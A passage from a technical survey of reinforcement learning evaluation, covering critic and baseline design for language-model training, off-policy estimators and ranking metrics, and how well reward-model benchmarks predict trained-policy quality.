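$$\log\frac{V(s_{t+1})}{1-V(s_{t+1})} - \log\frac{V(s_t)}{1-V(s_t)} = \log\frac{P(a_t \mid s_t,\ \text{success})}{P(a_t \mid s_t,\ \text{failure})}$$

In the divisor problem, 40% of successful solutions start with the factorisation, but only 10% of failed ones do. The ratio is 4, so the odds of success rise from 1:1 to 4:1 and the value rises from 0.5 to 0.8. TPPO's critic outputs one such change per token, adds up the changes and converts the sum into a probability. It learns only from final outcomes, using the log-loss.

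On seven maths benchmarks, average accuracy rose from 34.6% with PPO to 41.6% with TPPO for a 4-billion-parameter model, and from 37.5% to 45.9% for an 8-billion-parameter model. The measured improvement in tracking was small by comparison. When Wang and colleagues trained different critics for the same fixed policy, the new critic predicted the direction of change correctly 52.7% of the time, compared with 50.7% for a standard critic trained with the log-loss. Noise in the reference values pulls both figures toward 50%, but better tracking of direction alone seems unlikely to explain the gain in policy accuracy.

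TPPO's critic also had a lower MAE than PPO's at every point in the solution on exam problems outside the training data. A standard critic trained with log-loss led to better policies than one trained with PPO's usual squared error. TPPO with squared error deteriorated early and stayed well below all the other versions.

Wang and colleagues argue that wrongly predicting the change in value between two steps reverses their relative credit. At $\lambda = 1$, the difference between the advantages of successive steps in a solution is the predicted change in value. The reversal occurs within a single solution but averages out over many, so it makes learning noisier without misdirecting it. At lower $\lambda$, the prediction error would add bias. TPPO outperformed PPO at $\lambda$ = 1, 0.95 and 0, so its benefit is not limited to one value of $\lambda$.

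They also report that the sign of the estimated advantage agreed with the reference 15 to 20 percentage points more often under TPPO. This is weak evidence of better credit assignment, because at $\lambda = 1$ the advantage is the final reward minus the prediction. Any prediction strictly between 0 and 1, however inaccurate, gives a positive advantage after every success and a negative one after every failure. TPPO's critic can only output values in this range, while a standard critic can go outside it.

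Results from the reasoning critic, the critic that sees other attempts, and TPPO all support the idea that better critics lead to better policies. But several metrics improved together in each case, so the results cannot show which one mattered. In theory, value error is the metric that matters directly at $\lambda = 1$. Testing this would require two critics with the same MSE but different rankings of next steps, or with the same rankings but different MSE.

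### Training without a critic

Many language models learn without any critic. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples a group of responses to each prompt and compares their rewards:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R)}{\operatorname{std}(R)}$$

If two of eight solutions are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Every token in a correct solution gets an advantage of +1.73, and every token in an incorrect one gets −0.58. A correct factorisation in a failed solution therefore gets the same negative advantage as the mistake that follows it. A related method, REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), compares each response's reward with the average reward of the others and does not divide by the standard deviation.

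As a value function, the group average cannot rank steps, because it assigns the same value to every state of a problem. It still works well in training. Liang and colleagues found that GRPO reached 45.2% and 48.3% for the two model sizes, compared with 43.5% and 47.9% for PPO with a standard critic. Wang and colleagues also found GRPO slightly ahead of PPO. In experiments by Shan and colleagues, however, a pretrained conventional critic beat GRPO by about 0.9 points on average over three runs each.

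The theory makes GRPO's success less surprising. At $\lambda = 1$, a baseline doesn't need to rank steps, and the policy learns which steps are good by averaging over many solutions. In the comparison by Chen and colleagues, the group average was also nearly as accurate as a PPO critic. GRPO's results therefore show that a standard critic adds little, but they leave open whether an accurate one would help.

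The group average has a cost of its own, because a program that can afford $B$ responses covers fewer prompts if it samples more responses to each. Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, show that with $m$ responses per prompt and a fixed baseline, the covariance of the estimated gradient is

$$\frac{\Sigma_{\text{within}} + m\,\Sigma_{\text{between}}}{B}$$

Here $\Sigma_{\text{within}}$ measures how much the gradient varies between responses to one prompt, and $\Sigma_{\text{between}}$ how much it varies between prompts. If the two are equal, eight responses per prompt give three times the variance of two responses per prompt.

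The POISE method needs only two responses per prompt. A small linear model takes as input the internal states that the policy already computes while generating a response, and estimates how often the policy succeeds on that prompt. The baseline for each response comes from the internal states of the other response.

POISE and RLOO with two responses per prompt sample the same number of responses and use one baseline for the whole response, so neither can rank steps. The only difference is that RLOO uses the other response's reward as the baseline, which is a very noisy estimate of the success rate. POISE averaged 58.1% on 17 benchmarks with one model and 49.9% with another, while RLOO averaged 56.4% and 48.3%. Of all these experiments, this comparison comes closest to isolating the effect of value error. It suggests that a more accurate baseline helps even when it contains no information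 about individual steps.

Choi and colleagues also compared POISE with PPO on seven maths benchmarks. POISE averaged 50.1% and PPO with a full-sized critic averaged 49.3%, so the separate critic did not raise the average score, although it required much more compute.

They also tested a baseline computed from the internal states of the same response that it helps to evaluate. With one response sampled per prompt, this version averaged 40.7%, while one that used only the internal states from reading the prompt reached 47.5%. The internal states at the end of a response contain information about how well it went, so good responses get a higher baseline and bad ones a lower baseline, which cancels part of the signal. In the extreme case, a baseline that predicted each response's reward exactly would have an MSE of zero against the returns, but every advantage would also be zero and the policy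 would learn nothing.

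## Choosing between policies from recorded data

A hospital may have records of thousands of patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and dozens of treatment policies that a program has learned from these records under different settings. Trying every policy on patients would be dangerous. Off-policy evaluation (OPE) instead uses data from another policy, called the behaviour policy $\pi_b$, to estimate how well each learned policy would do. Here the behaviour policy is the doctors' practice. The hospital can then deploy the policy with the highest estimate or test a few of the most promising ones.

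The average return in the records doesn't reveal a new policy's value, because it measures only the behaviour policy.

### Two ways to estimate a policy's value

Importance sampling gives more weight to recorded episodes that the new policy would have been more likely to produce:

1. At each step of an episode, divide the probability that the new policy would take the recorded action by the probability that the behaviour policy would take it.
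2. Multiply these ratios to get the episode's weight.
3. Take the weighted average of the recorded returns.

For episodes $j$ with returns $G_j$, the estimate is

$$\hat V^\pi = \frac{\sum_j w_j G_j}{\sum_j w_j}, \qquad w_j = \prod_t \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

The method needs no value function, but long episodes make it unreliable. In *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Tang and Wiens (2021) use a simulated sepsis task with eight possible treatments and 10,000 recorded episodes in which a random policy chose the treatment. A policy with one fixed treatment per state has only a 1 in 32,768 chance of matching five random choices in a row, and a single mismatch sets an episode's weight to zero. Tang and Wiens therefore let each policy deviate from its preferred treatment 1% of the time. A mismatch still makes the weight 693 times smaller than a match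 would, so a few episodes can dominate the estimate.

Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE), one of the two training methods in the Bellman error experiments, learns the action values of the new policy:

1. For each recorded step, compute the target $r + \gamma \hat Q(s', a')$, where $a'$ is the action the new policy would take next, not the recorded one.
2. Fit $\hat Q$ to these targets by regression, then recompute the targets and repeat, so that later rewards gradually reach earlier states.
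3. Average $\hat Q$ over the recorded starting states, with the new policy choosing the first action.

FQE uses every recorded step, so its estimates are less noisy than those from importance sampling. However, it has to extrapolate the values of actions that are rare in the data, and errors from each round of regression carry over to the next. It also needs a new series of regressions for every candidate policy, while importance sampling needs only one model of the behaviour policy for all of them.

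Most comparisons include two other kinds of estimator. A model-based estimator learns a simulator from the data and runs each policy in it. A doubly robust estimator starts from a learned value function and uses importance weights to correct its errors.

### Absolute error, rank correlation and regret

Researchers usually score these estimators on absolute error, Spearman's rank correlation and regret@k. The last is the value lost by running the $k$ policies with the highest estimates and keeping the best of them:

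$$\text{regret@}k = \max_{i} V_i - \max_{j \in \text{top } k} V_j$$

Suppose three estimators each score five policies.

| Policy | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 90 | 50 | 40 | 30 | 20 |
| Estimator 1 | 900 | 800 | 700 | 600 | 500 |
| Estimator 2 | 55 | 60 | 42 | 31 | 22 |
| Estimator 3 | 88 | 25 | 30 | 40 | 50 |

| | Mean absolute error | Spearman's rho | Regret@1 | Regret@2 |
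|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimator 1 | 654 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Estimator 2 | 10 | 0.9 | 40 | 0 |
| Estimator 3 | 15.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Estimator 1 is useless as a forecast but picks the best policy. Estimator 2 has the lowest error and a high rank correlation, but its one ranking mistake is at the top, so it picks a policy that is 40 worse than the best. Estimator 3 picks the best policy but reverses the order of the other four. This lowers its rank correlation to 0 but doesn't affect the result, because only the top pick matters.

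Regret figures from different papers may be on different scales. *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* divides regret by the value of the best policy, which would give 0.44 for estimator 2. *Supervised Off-Policy Ranking* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) divides it by the gap between the values of the best and worst policies, which would give 0.57.

Rank correlation has a worse problem, because some papers print the formula for Pearson's r under that name. *Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation* (Fu, Norouzi and colleagues, 2021) and *Adversarial Counterfactual Environment Model Learning* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2022) both do this in their appendices. The appendix of *HOPE* (2023), a paper on OPE for teaching and healthcare, correctly applies the formula to ranks. *Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation* describes its metric in words as a correlation between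 rankings, so its formula may be only a misprint. But implementing the formula as printed would give estimator 3 a score of 0.68 instead of 0.

### Choosing training settings

Policies trained on recorded data depend heavily on settings such as the learning rate and network size. *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* tests whether value estimates can be used to choose between these settings. For each of several simulated control tasks, the researchers trained 256 policies with three algorithms. Behaviour cloning imitates the recorded actions. Critic-regularised regression (CRR) also imitates them, but favours those that a critic rates highly. D4PG trains a policy to choose the actions with the highest predicted value, whether or not they resemble the recorded ones.

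The critics from training overestimated the policies' values on every task, most for D4PG and least for behaviour cloning. On tasks with a simulated humanoid, D4PG's policies had the highest estimated values but performed worst. An algorithm that maximises a critic's predictions tends to find actions whose values the critic overestimates.

Re-estimating the values with FQE reduced the overestimation and improved the ranking. Among policies from behaviour cloning or from CRR, the rank correlation was above 0.9 on most tasks, and regret@5 was often close to zero. On the humanoid tasks, the correlation remained low among the D4PG policies and among all 256 policies together.

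The overestimation differs between algorithms, so it does not cancel out in comparisons between their policies. Estimates are therefore safer for comparing settings of one algorithm than for comparing different algorithms.

FQE also has settings, which nobody can tune against true values when those are unknown. The researchers found that FQE was not very sensitive to the number of training steps, but they left open the general problem of how to choose its settings. *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments* (2026) addresses this problem. Picking the policy with the smallest temporal-difference error, which is related to the Bellman error, is not a good substitute because this error ranked the policies poorly.

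### The DOPE benchmark

Fu and colleagues built the DOPE (Deep Off-Policy Evaluation) benchmark to compare estimators on the same policies and data. Each task has 10 to 96 policies, and they ran each policy at least 1,000 times to find its true value. In one group of tasks, RL Unplugged, the data cover a wide range of behaviour and the candidate policies learned from those data. In the other, D4RL, the candidates learned by interacting with the environment, so they often act differently from the policy that produced the data. Fu and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.69 for RL Unplugged and 0.25 for D4RL.

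The table gives medians over the nine RL Unplugged tasks for five of the eight estimators. The two versions of FQE differ mainly in their loss function. Regret is scaled so that the gap between the best and worst policies is 1.

| Estimator | Absolute error | Rank correlation | Regret@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-based, autoregressive | 9.7 | 0.90 | 0.04 |
| FQE, distributional | 12.7 | 0.69 | 0.11 |
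| Doubly robust | 24.6 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| FQE, squared error | 27.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Importance sampling | 44.3 | −0.17 | 0.54 |

The metrics mostly agree here. One exception is the doubly robust estimator, which has lower error than FQE with squared error but ranks policies less well. Its importance weights may reduce FQE's bias while adding noise that differs from policy to policy.

Individual tasks show larger disagreements. In one, a robot arm has to insert a peg.

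| Estimator | Absolute error | Rank correlation | Regret@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-based, autoregressive | 9.7 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| FQE, distributional | 12.7 | −0.23 | 0.73 |
| Importance sampling | 12.8 | −0.25 | 0.22 |
| Variational power method | 22.0 | 0.41 | 0.32 |

FQE and importance sampling are almost tied on error and on rank correlation, but the best policy in FQE's top five is far worse than the best in importance sampling's top five. The variational power method, which estimates how much more often the new policy would visit each state and action than the recorded data does, has a much higher error than FQE but ranks the policies better.

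The estimators also fail in different ways. When the autoregressive model did worse than distributional FQE, it gave all policies similar values, which makes their order unreliable even if the errors are moderate. When distributional FQE did worse, it severely overestimated poor policies. A few such overestimates can fill the top five with poor policies but have much less effect on the average error and the rank correlation.

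On the D4RL tasks, FQE with squared error had the lowest absolute error and regret@1, but importance sampling and the doubly robust estimator had higher rank correlations. In the hardest of these tasks, where a four-legged robot has to find its way through a maze, importance sampling was the only method whose rank correlation was consistently above zero. Yet in one large maze its error was 0.62, compared with 0.02 for the variational power method. If policies rarely reach the goal, predicting a value near zero for all of them gives a small error.

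*Trajectory World Models for Heterogeneous Environments* (2025) still reports all three metrics and describes Energy-based Transition Models, a model-based estimator, as the state of the art on DOPE.

*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026), which compares robot policies in simulation rather than from recorded data, adds a metric that measures the size of ranking mistakes. For each policy, the metric takes the largest gap in true performance between that policy and any policy it is misranked against, then averages these gaps over all policies. In the five-policy example, this gives 0 for estimator 1, 16 for estimator 2 and 20 for estimator 3. The metric reflects mistakes with large performance gaps better than Spearman's rho does, but it still scores estimator 2 better than estimator 3, although only estimator 3 picks the best policy.

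### Ranking treatment policies

Tang and Wiens leave MSE out of their comparison because, they argue, estimates used to pick a good policy need to correlate with the true values but not match them. They trained 96 sepsis policies with different network sizes, learning rates and training lengths. The return is +1 if the patient survives and −1 if the patient dies, and the simulator supplies each policy's exact value.

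| Estimator | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| FQE | 0.89 |
| Importance sampling | 0.74 |
| Model-based | 0.66 |
| Doubly robust, with FQE | 0.64 |

The model-based estimator ranked the policies reasonably well, even though it gave almost all of them a value close to 0, well below the truth for the better policies. It would have scored badly on an error metric. Importance sampling did much better here than in most DOPE tasks, perhaps because a random behaviour policy tries every treatment in every situation. The doubly robust estimator ranked policies less accurately than either of the methods it combines, and the policy it ranked first sometimes had a regret above 0.5.

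All four estimators had regret close to zero at $k = 5$ and $k = 10$. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because ten policies chosen at random from the 96 include at least one of the ten best 69% of the time.

Tang and Wiens also combined two estimators to save computation. They used importance sampling to narrow the 96 policies to 24, then ranked those with FQE. Regret was lower than when they ranked all 96 with FQE alone.

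### Learning the order directly

Companies often know how well their earlier policies performed, for example from clicks on recommendations. Jin and colleagues use this information to train a model that only ranks policies. The model takes recorded states and the action a policy would choose in each, and outputs a score for the policy. They train it with the Bradley-Terry loss, using pairs of policies instead of pairs of outputs. The model does not use the recorded rewards.

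They trained it on 30 policies of known rank for each of three simulated robots. They then compared it with FQE, importance sampling and two other estimators on 12 combinations of robot and dataset. On new policies from the same training run as the 30, it had the best rank correlation in 10 cases and the best regret@3 in all 12. But on policies from other algorithms, it had the best rank correlation in 5 cases and the best regret@3 in 6.

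The comparison between ranking and value estimation is confounded because only the ranking model had access to policies of known rank. Its performance dropped on unfamiliar policies, which suggests that it partly learned to recognise how far a particular training run had progressed. The model is most useful when new candidates resemble policies that have already been deployed.

### The risk of testing bad policies

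Kiyohara, Kishimoto and colleagues (2023) object in *Towards Assessing and Benchmarking Risk-Return Tradeoff of Off-Policy Evaluation* that none of the three usual metrics measures the harm done during testing. Companies often try the top $k$ policies on real users before choosing one. Regret@k depends only on the best of these policies, so it doesn't measure how much the others harm users during the test.

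In one constructed example, two estimators have the same MSE (11.3), rank correlation (0.413) and regret@1 (0). The first underestimates some of the best policies, while the second overestimates some bad ones. Only the second ranks bad policies in its top three.

Their alternative, SharpeRatio@k, borrows from finance, where the Sharpe ratio divides an investment's gain by its volatility:

$$\text{SharpeRatio@}k = \frac{\text{best@}k - V^{\pi_b}}{\text{std@}k}$$

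Here best@k is the highest true value among the top $k$ policies, std@k is the standard deviation of those policies' true values, and $V^{\pi_b}$ is the value of the behaviour policy. Suppose the behaviour policy has a value of 5.

| True values of the top three | Gain of the best | Standard deviation | SharpeRatio@3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 9, 8 | 5 | 0.82 | 6.1 |
| 10, 9, 1 | 5 | 4.03 | 1.2 |
| 6.1, 6, 6 | 1.1 | 0.05 | 23.3 |

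The ratio differs between the first two sets, which have the same regret@3. But the third set ranks highest by this ratio, although every policy in the first set is better than every policy in the third. Standard deviation measures how much the policies differ, not how many of them are worse than current practice. Reporting the worst value in the top $k$ beside regret@k would show more directly how bad a policy chosen from the top $k$ could be.

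In experiments with seven control tasks and ten runs of each, the best estimator according to SharpeRatio@5 differed from the best according to rank correlation in 36 of 70 cases, according to MSE in 42 and according to regret@1 in 59. These counts show that the choice of metric affects which estimator is selected, but not that selecting by SharpeRatio@5 is better. There is more direct evidence from a task in which a car had to climb a hill, where the estimator rated best by both MSE and regret@1 made some of the worst policy selections once $k$ was above 3.

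### Is any candidate better than the current policy?

A ranking of candidate policies can't show whether the best one is worth deploying. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that judging the cost and danger of using a policy may still require an absolute measure of its quality. The current policy's value is usually known because the records contain its returns. The estimate for the best candidate has to be accurate enough to compare with that value.

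Suppose the current policy in the five-policy example is worth 95. All five candidates are worse, since the best is worth 90. Estimator 1 has a perfect rank correlation and no regret, but it values every candidate at 500 or more, so all five look like large improvements.

Running the current policy through the same estimator would probably not solve the problem, because the estimator is unlikely to overestimate all policies equally. The data come from the current policy, so the estimates should be most accurate for that policy's actions. In the experiments on training settings, overestimation was smallest for policies that stayed close to the data. The current policy would therefore probably look worse than candidates that are no better.

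Underestimates can also lead to the wrong choice. If the current policy is worth 70, relying on estimator 2 means wrongly rejecting all five candidates, because its highest estimate is 60. Replacing the current policy with A would have increased the value by 20. Estimator 2 has the lowest mean absolute error of the three, but its estimate for A, the one policy that matters for this decision, is off by 35.

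## Reward models: does ranking accuracy predict the trained policy?

A team that trains a language model with a reward model must choose the reward model before the trained policy exists. It could train a policy with each candidate and keep the best one, but *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls this prohibitively expensive. Most teams instead rely on a benchmark, a fixed set of prompts with outputs of known quality. Running a reward model with 8 billion parameters through one such benchmark, RewardBench 2, takes Malik and colleagues about eight minutes.

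Such a benchmark helps only if a high accuracy on it leads to a good policy. Researchers test this in three steps:

1. Measure the accuracy of many reward models on the benchmark.
2. Use each one to train a policy or to pick outputs by best-of-n, keeping everything else the same.
3. Score the results by a separate standard and correlate these scores with the accuracies.

Each reward model contributes one point to this correlation, however many prompts the benchmark contains. With few reward models, the result is therefore very uncertain. If an experiment finds a correlation of 0.7, the usual 95% confidence interval is:

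| Reward models in the experiment | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 6 | −0.26 to 0.96 |
| 9 | 0.07 to 0.93 |
| 17 | 0.33 to 0.88 |
| 113 | 0.59 to 0.78 |

### Ten reward models that take turns as the truth

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on about 105,000 preference pairs. Before training each one, they swapped the preferred and rejected outputs in a different share of the pairs. They then treated each reward model in turn as the truth and the other nine as imperfect substitutes, which gave 90 combinations. They measured accuracy as the share of RewardBench pairs that a substitute ordered the same way as the truth.

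They measured the outcome as a share of the possible gain:

$$\text{share of gain} = \frac{J(\pi) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_0)}$$

Here $J$ is a policy's average true reward, $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, $\pi$ is the policy optimised with the substitute, and $\pi^*$ is the policy optimised in the same way with the truth. If the average true reward is 1.0 at the start, 2.4 with the substitute and 3.0 with the truth, optimising with the substitute achieves 1.4/2.0 = 70% of the possible gain. A negative value means optimising with the substitute made the policy worse.

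Wen and colleagues optimised the policy in two ways. Best-of-n picked one of 1,280 outputs per prompt. PPO trained the policy without the usual KL penalty for moving away from the starting policy.

| Correlation between accuracy and outcome | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Pearson | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Kendall | 0.66 | 0.47 |

The Kendall's tau values imply that the more accurate of two reward models gave the better result in about 83% of pairs with best-of-n and 73% with PPO. Reward models with similar accuracy often led to quite different results.

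A team usually wants only the best reward model, so Wen and colleagues also checked where the most accurate substitute ranked by outcome. They averaged the reciprocal of its rank (1 for first place, 0.5 for second and so on). The average was 0.63 with best-of-n and 0.52 with PPO, compared with 0.31 for a random pick from nine.

The PPO figures may not be very stable. In an appendix, Wen and colleagues report testing the same reward models with several KL penalties. With no penalty, the Spearman correlation was 0.48, compared with 0.61 in the main experiment. A moderate penalty raised it to 0.67, but the most accurate reward model then produced the best policy less often.

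The ground truth in this experiment is also artificial. Randomly swapping labels produces reward models that differ mainly in the amount of noise in their training data, while real reward models can have systematic faults, such as a preference for long answers. Wen and colleagues also tested existing reward models by using each to choose from 32 outputs, with GPT-4o as the judge. Higher accuracy on RewardBench again went with better results, but reward models with similar accuracy again differed in their results.

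### What accuracy would predict if errors were pure noise

Wen and colleagues calculate how much of the apparent gain should be real if a reward model's score is the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. If an output scores $c$ above average, its true reward is on average $dc$ above average, where

$$d = \frac{\sigma_{\text{true}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{true}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{noise}}^2} = r^2$$

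and $r$ is the correlation between scores and true rewards. They solve the relation between $d$ and accuracy numerically, but the arcsine formula for normal data gives it exactly:

$$d = \sin^2\left(\pi\left(\text{accuracy} - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\right)$$

At an accuracy of 65%, only 21% of the apparent gain is real. At 75% it is half, and at 90% it is 90%.

With best-of-n, some measured values of $d$ were far from this curve, so the errors must have depended on the output in ways that independent noise does not. Accuracy alone cannot measure such differences.

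### Which test pairs predict best

The choice of test pairs changes how well accuracy predicts the outcome. Wen and colleagues sorted several outputs per prompt by true reward and built test sets from different parts of the ranking. Accuracy was most predictive for best-of-n on pairs of a middling and a poor output, and for PPO on pairs of a very good and a middling output. They suggest that PPO moves the policy further, so the reward model has to judge very good outputs correctly. This cannot be the whole explanation, since picking the best of 1,280 outputs also depends on how the reward model ranks the top outputs.

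Testing on outputs from the model that will be optimised brought no consistent benefit. For best-of-n, the Spearman correlation was 0.64 when the test used these outputs and 0.75 when it used RewardBench's original ones, which come from many models. For PPO, the correlations were 0.65 and 0.61 respectively, a difference within the variation between test sets.

How well accuracy predicts the outcome also depends on the type of prompt. With best-of-n, accuracy on maths prompts had a correlation of 0.61 with the outcome on maths prompts, while accuracy on coding prompts had a correlation of only 0.24. With PPO, the correlation between maths accuracy and the maths outcome was only 0.15. PPO trains one policy on all the prompts at once, so a reward model's mistakes on one kind of prompt may affect the policy's answers to another.

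Wen and colleagues then had GPT-4o rewrite a growing share of the test prompts, so that fewer of them matched the prompts used to measure the outcome. As the share grew, the correlation changed little for best-of-n but fell steadily for PPO. Public benchmarks rarely contain the prompts a team will train on, so accuracy on one may predict PPO results less well than these experiments suggest.

### Accuracy compared with other metrics

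With five outputs per prompt instead of two, one can compute a correlation within each prompt and average over prompts. The table shows the Spearman correlation between each metric and the outcome.

| Metric | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, two outputs per prompt | 0.635 | 0.642 |
| Accuracy, five outputs | 0.656 | 0.671 |
| Pearson's r, five outputs | 0.663 | 0.685 |
| Spearman's rho, five outputs | 0.664 | 0.680 |
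| Kendall's tau, five outputs | 0.665 | 0.686 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.173 | 0.063 |

Accuracy and the three correlations with five outputs differ too little to matter. Without ties, accuracy is (1 + tau)/2, so these two metrics must rank reward models identically on the same test set. The 0.01 gap between them roughly indicates how much of the table is noise.

Extra outputs per prompt helped a little. When Wen and colleagues kept the total number of outputs fixed, using more outputs per prompt generally worked better than using more prompts. But ranking five outputs takes more human comparisons than ranking two. When the number of noisy comparisons was fixed instead, extra outputs still helped to predict best-of-n results but gave no significant advantage for PPO.

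Calibration error predicted almost nothing. Here it measures whether the differences between a reward model's scores match the probabilities in the Bradley-Terry formula. Doubling all the scores changes this error but not the output that best-of-n picks. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) finds that the best-calibrated reward models on RewardBench 2 also tend to be accurate, but the calibration and accuracy rankings only partly agree.

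### Human votes as the standard

Frick and colleagues used people as the final judges. Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), contains 16,038 human choices between answers from 20 language models. The choices come from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous answers. Another part of the benchmark has questions with checkable answers and 32 outputs per question.

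To test the benchmark, Frick and colleagues had nine well-known reward models each score 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, the highest-scoring answer and a lower-ranked one formed a training pair. They then trained a copy of Llama 3.1 8B on each reward model's pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that makes preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones without a separate reinforcement learning stage. Visitors to Chatbot Arena cast 12,190 votes on the resulting models and three models without this training.

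The nine trained models scored between 1172 and 1216, and the original Llama scored 1178. On the usual scale for such ratings, the best trained model would win about 56% of votes against the worst. Four of the reward models produced policies that scored slightly below the original, but within the margin of error.

Frick and colleagues found that accuracy on the human choices was the best predictor. Correlating their published metrics with the final scores gives:

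| Metric on the human choices | What it compares with human votes | Correlation with final score |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Individual choices | 0.71 |
| Row-wise Pearson | Win rates of the 20 models against each other | 0.33 |
| Kendall's tau | Ranking of the 20 models | 0.06 |
| Spearman's rho | Ranking of the 20 models | −0.05 |
| Brier score | Confidence in the ranking of the 20 models | −0.06 |

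This does not contradict the results of Wen and colleagues, whose rank correlations compare outputs for the same prompt. In PPE, a reward model can get a good rank correlation by recognising which language models are better on average, even if it often misjudges individual answers. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B had the highest Spearman's rho of the nine, 0.95, but the lowest accuracy, 56.6%, and its policy was among the worst. The Brier score also evaluates predictions about whole language models, so PPE does not test whether the error of individual reward scores predicts how well the trained policy performs.

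Accuracy's lead depends on few data points. Two reward models from the same series, Athene-RM-70B and Athene-RM-8B, had the highest accuracies, and the policies trained with them performed best. Without these two models, the correlation between accuracy and policy performance drops from 0.71 to 0.28.

A reward model can also gain accuracy on human choices by preferring longer answers. A simple rule that favours the longer answer was right in 59.8% of the choices, but in only 6.1% of those where people preferred the shorter answer. Overall, the rule was more accurate than three of the nine reward models, and one of those three, OffsetBias, produced the fourth-best policy.

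A reward model's accuracy in its weakest area may matter more than its average accuracy. When Frick and colleagues scored each reward model by its lowest accuracies across categories such as coding and maths, the correlation with the final scores reached 0.80. They suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one area.

The experiment used DPO, which limits what it can show about PPO. The reward models scored only answers from the original Llama, not answers from a policy that training had already changed. In this respect the experiment is closer to best-of-n than to PPO, and Frick and colleagues caution that the results may not carry over to other training methods.

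### RewardBench 2: good at selecting, poor at training

Malik and colleagues tested both uses with the same starting policy, Tülu 3 8B SFT. For best-of-n, each of 113 reward models picked one of 16 outputs per prompt on seven tasks, including maths, coding and factual questions. A reward model's average result across these tasks had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with its RewardBench 2 score, which is strong evidence given the number of reward models.

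For the second test, they trained the policy with PPO, using 17 of their own reward models. Before PPO, the policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. The best-of-16 and PPO columns use different sets of tasks, so their absolute scores are not comparable.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tülu, with training prompts like the policy's | 9 | 50–69 | 48–54 | 59.5–60.7 |
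| Built on Tülu, deliberately trained on swapped labels | 3 | 6–42 | 21–50 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built on Tülu, with other training prompts | 2 | 66–67 | 49–50 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69–73 | 55–56 | 54.5–56.4 |

The three reward models built on Llama had the highest benchmark scores and were the best at choosing among 16 outputs, but they hardly improved the policy in PPO. The nine reward models in the top row differed by 19 points on the benchmark, but their policies finished within 1.2 points of each other. Without the three deliberately bad reward models, the benchmark score has a correlation of 0.65 with best-of-16 results and −0.72 with PPO results.

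Malik and colleagues conclude that the reward model and the policy should come from the same lineage, meaning the same line of successive training stages. Tülu and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct both come from the same base model, so even a difference in later training seems to matter. The gap remained when they repeated the training with a smaller KL penalty. They found the same pattern with four other benchmark scores, including both parts of PPE, so it is not specific to RewardBench 2.

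The evidence for the lineage effect still comes from three reward models, all from one other lineage. The practical advice is to train one's own starting model with the recipe of a high-scoring reward model, instead of using that reward model itself.

### Why training is harder to predict

Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores. Suppose two reward models score three outputs for the same prompt.

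| | Output A | Output B | Output C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores from model 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Scores from model 2 | 0 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Advantages from model 1 | −0.63 | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Advantages from model 2 | −0.37 | −0.27 | +0.63 |

Both models rank the outputs identically, so they have the same accuracy, and best-of-3 picks output C with both. A policy-gradient method such as PPO or GRPO subtracts a baseline from each score, here the average of the three. Training therefore makes output B more likely with model 1 but less likely with model 2. GRPO also divides the resulting advantages by their standard deviation, which does not change their signs. The spacing of the scores also affects how fast the policy learns, which is one reason Razin and colleagues argue that accuracy alone does not make a reward model good for training a policy.

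The two methods also differ in how much more likely they can make a rare output. Best-of-16 can make an output at most 16 times as likely as before, because each of the 16 samples has only the original chance of producing it. If the policy writes a certain kind of bad answer once in a million attempts, best-of-16 returns one at most 16 times in a million, even if the reward model gives it the highest possible score. PPO has no such limit, because each update makes high-scoring outputs more common and the next round starts from the changed policy. A rare output can therefore eventually become typical.

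A benchmark tests a reward model on fixed outputs. These can be similar to the outputs best-of-n chooses from, but they can't include the ones a policy will produce only after training has changed it. This would explain why the Llama-based reward models were good at selecting Tülu's outputs but poor at training Tülu. They judged the starting policy's outputs well, but training also depended on their scores for later outputs. Malik and colleagues don't test this explanation directly, but they do find that reward models rank outputs from their own lineage somewhat higher than other reward models do, so lineage affects more than overall accuracy.

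### Six reward models and personal preferences

*Personalized RewardBench* tests whether reward models can recognise what a particular user wants. It contains 2,830 pairs of answers of similar general quality, where one meets the user's criteria and the other violates them. To test whether accuracy on these pairs predicts how well a policy's answers meet users' criteria, the researchers used six reward models with a very small policy of 0.5 billion parameters. A larger language model checked the final answers against each user's criteria.

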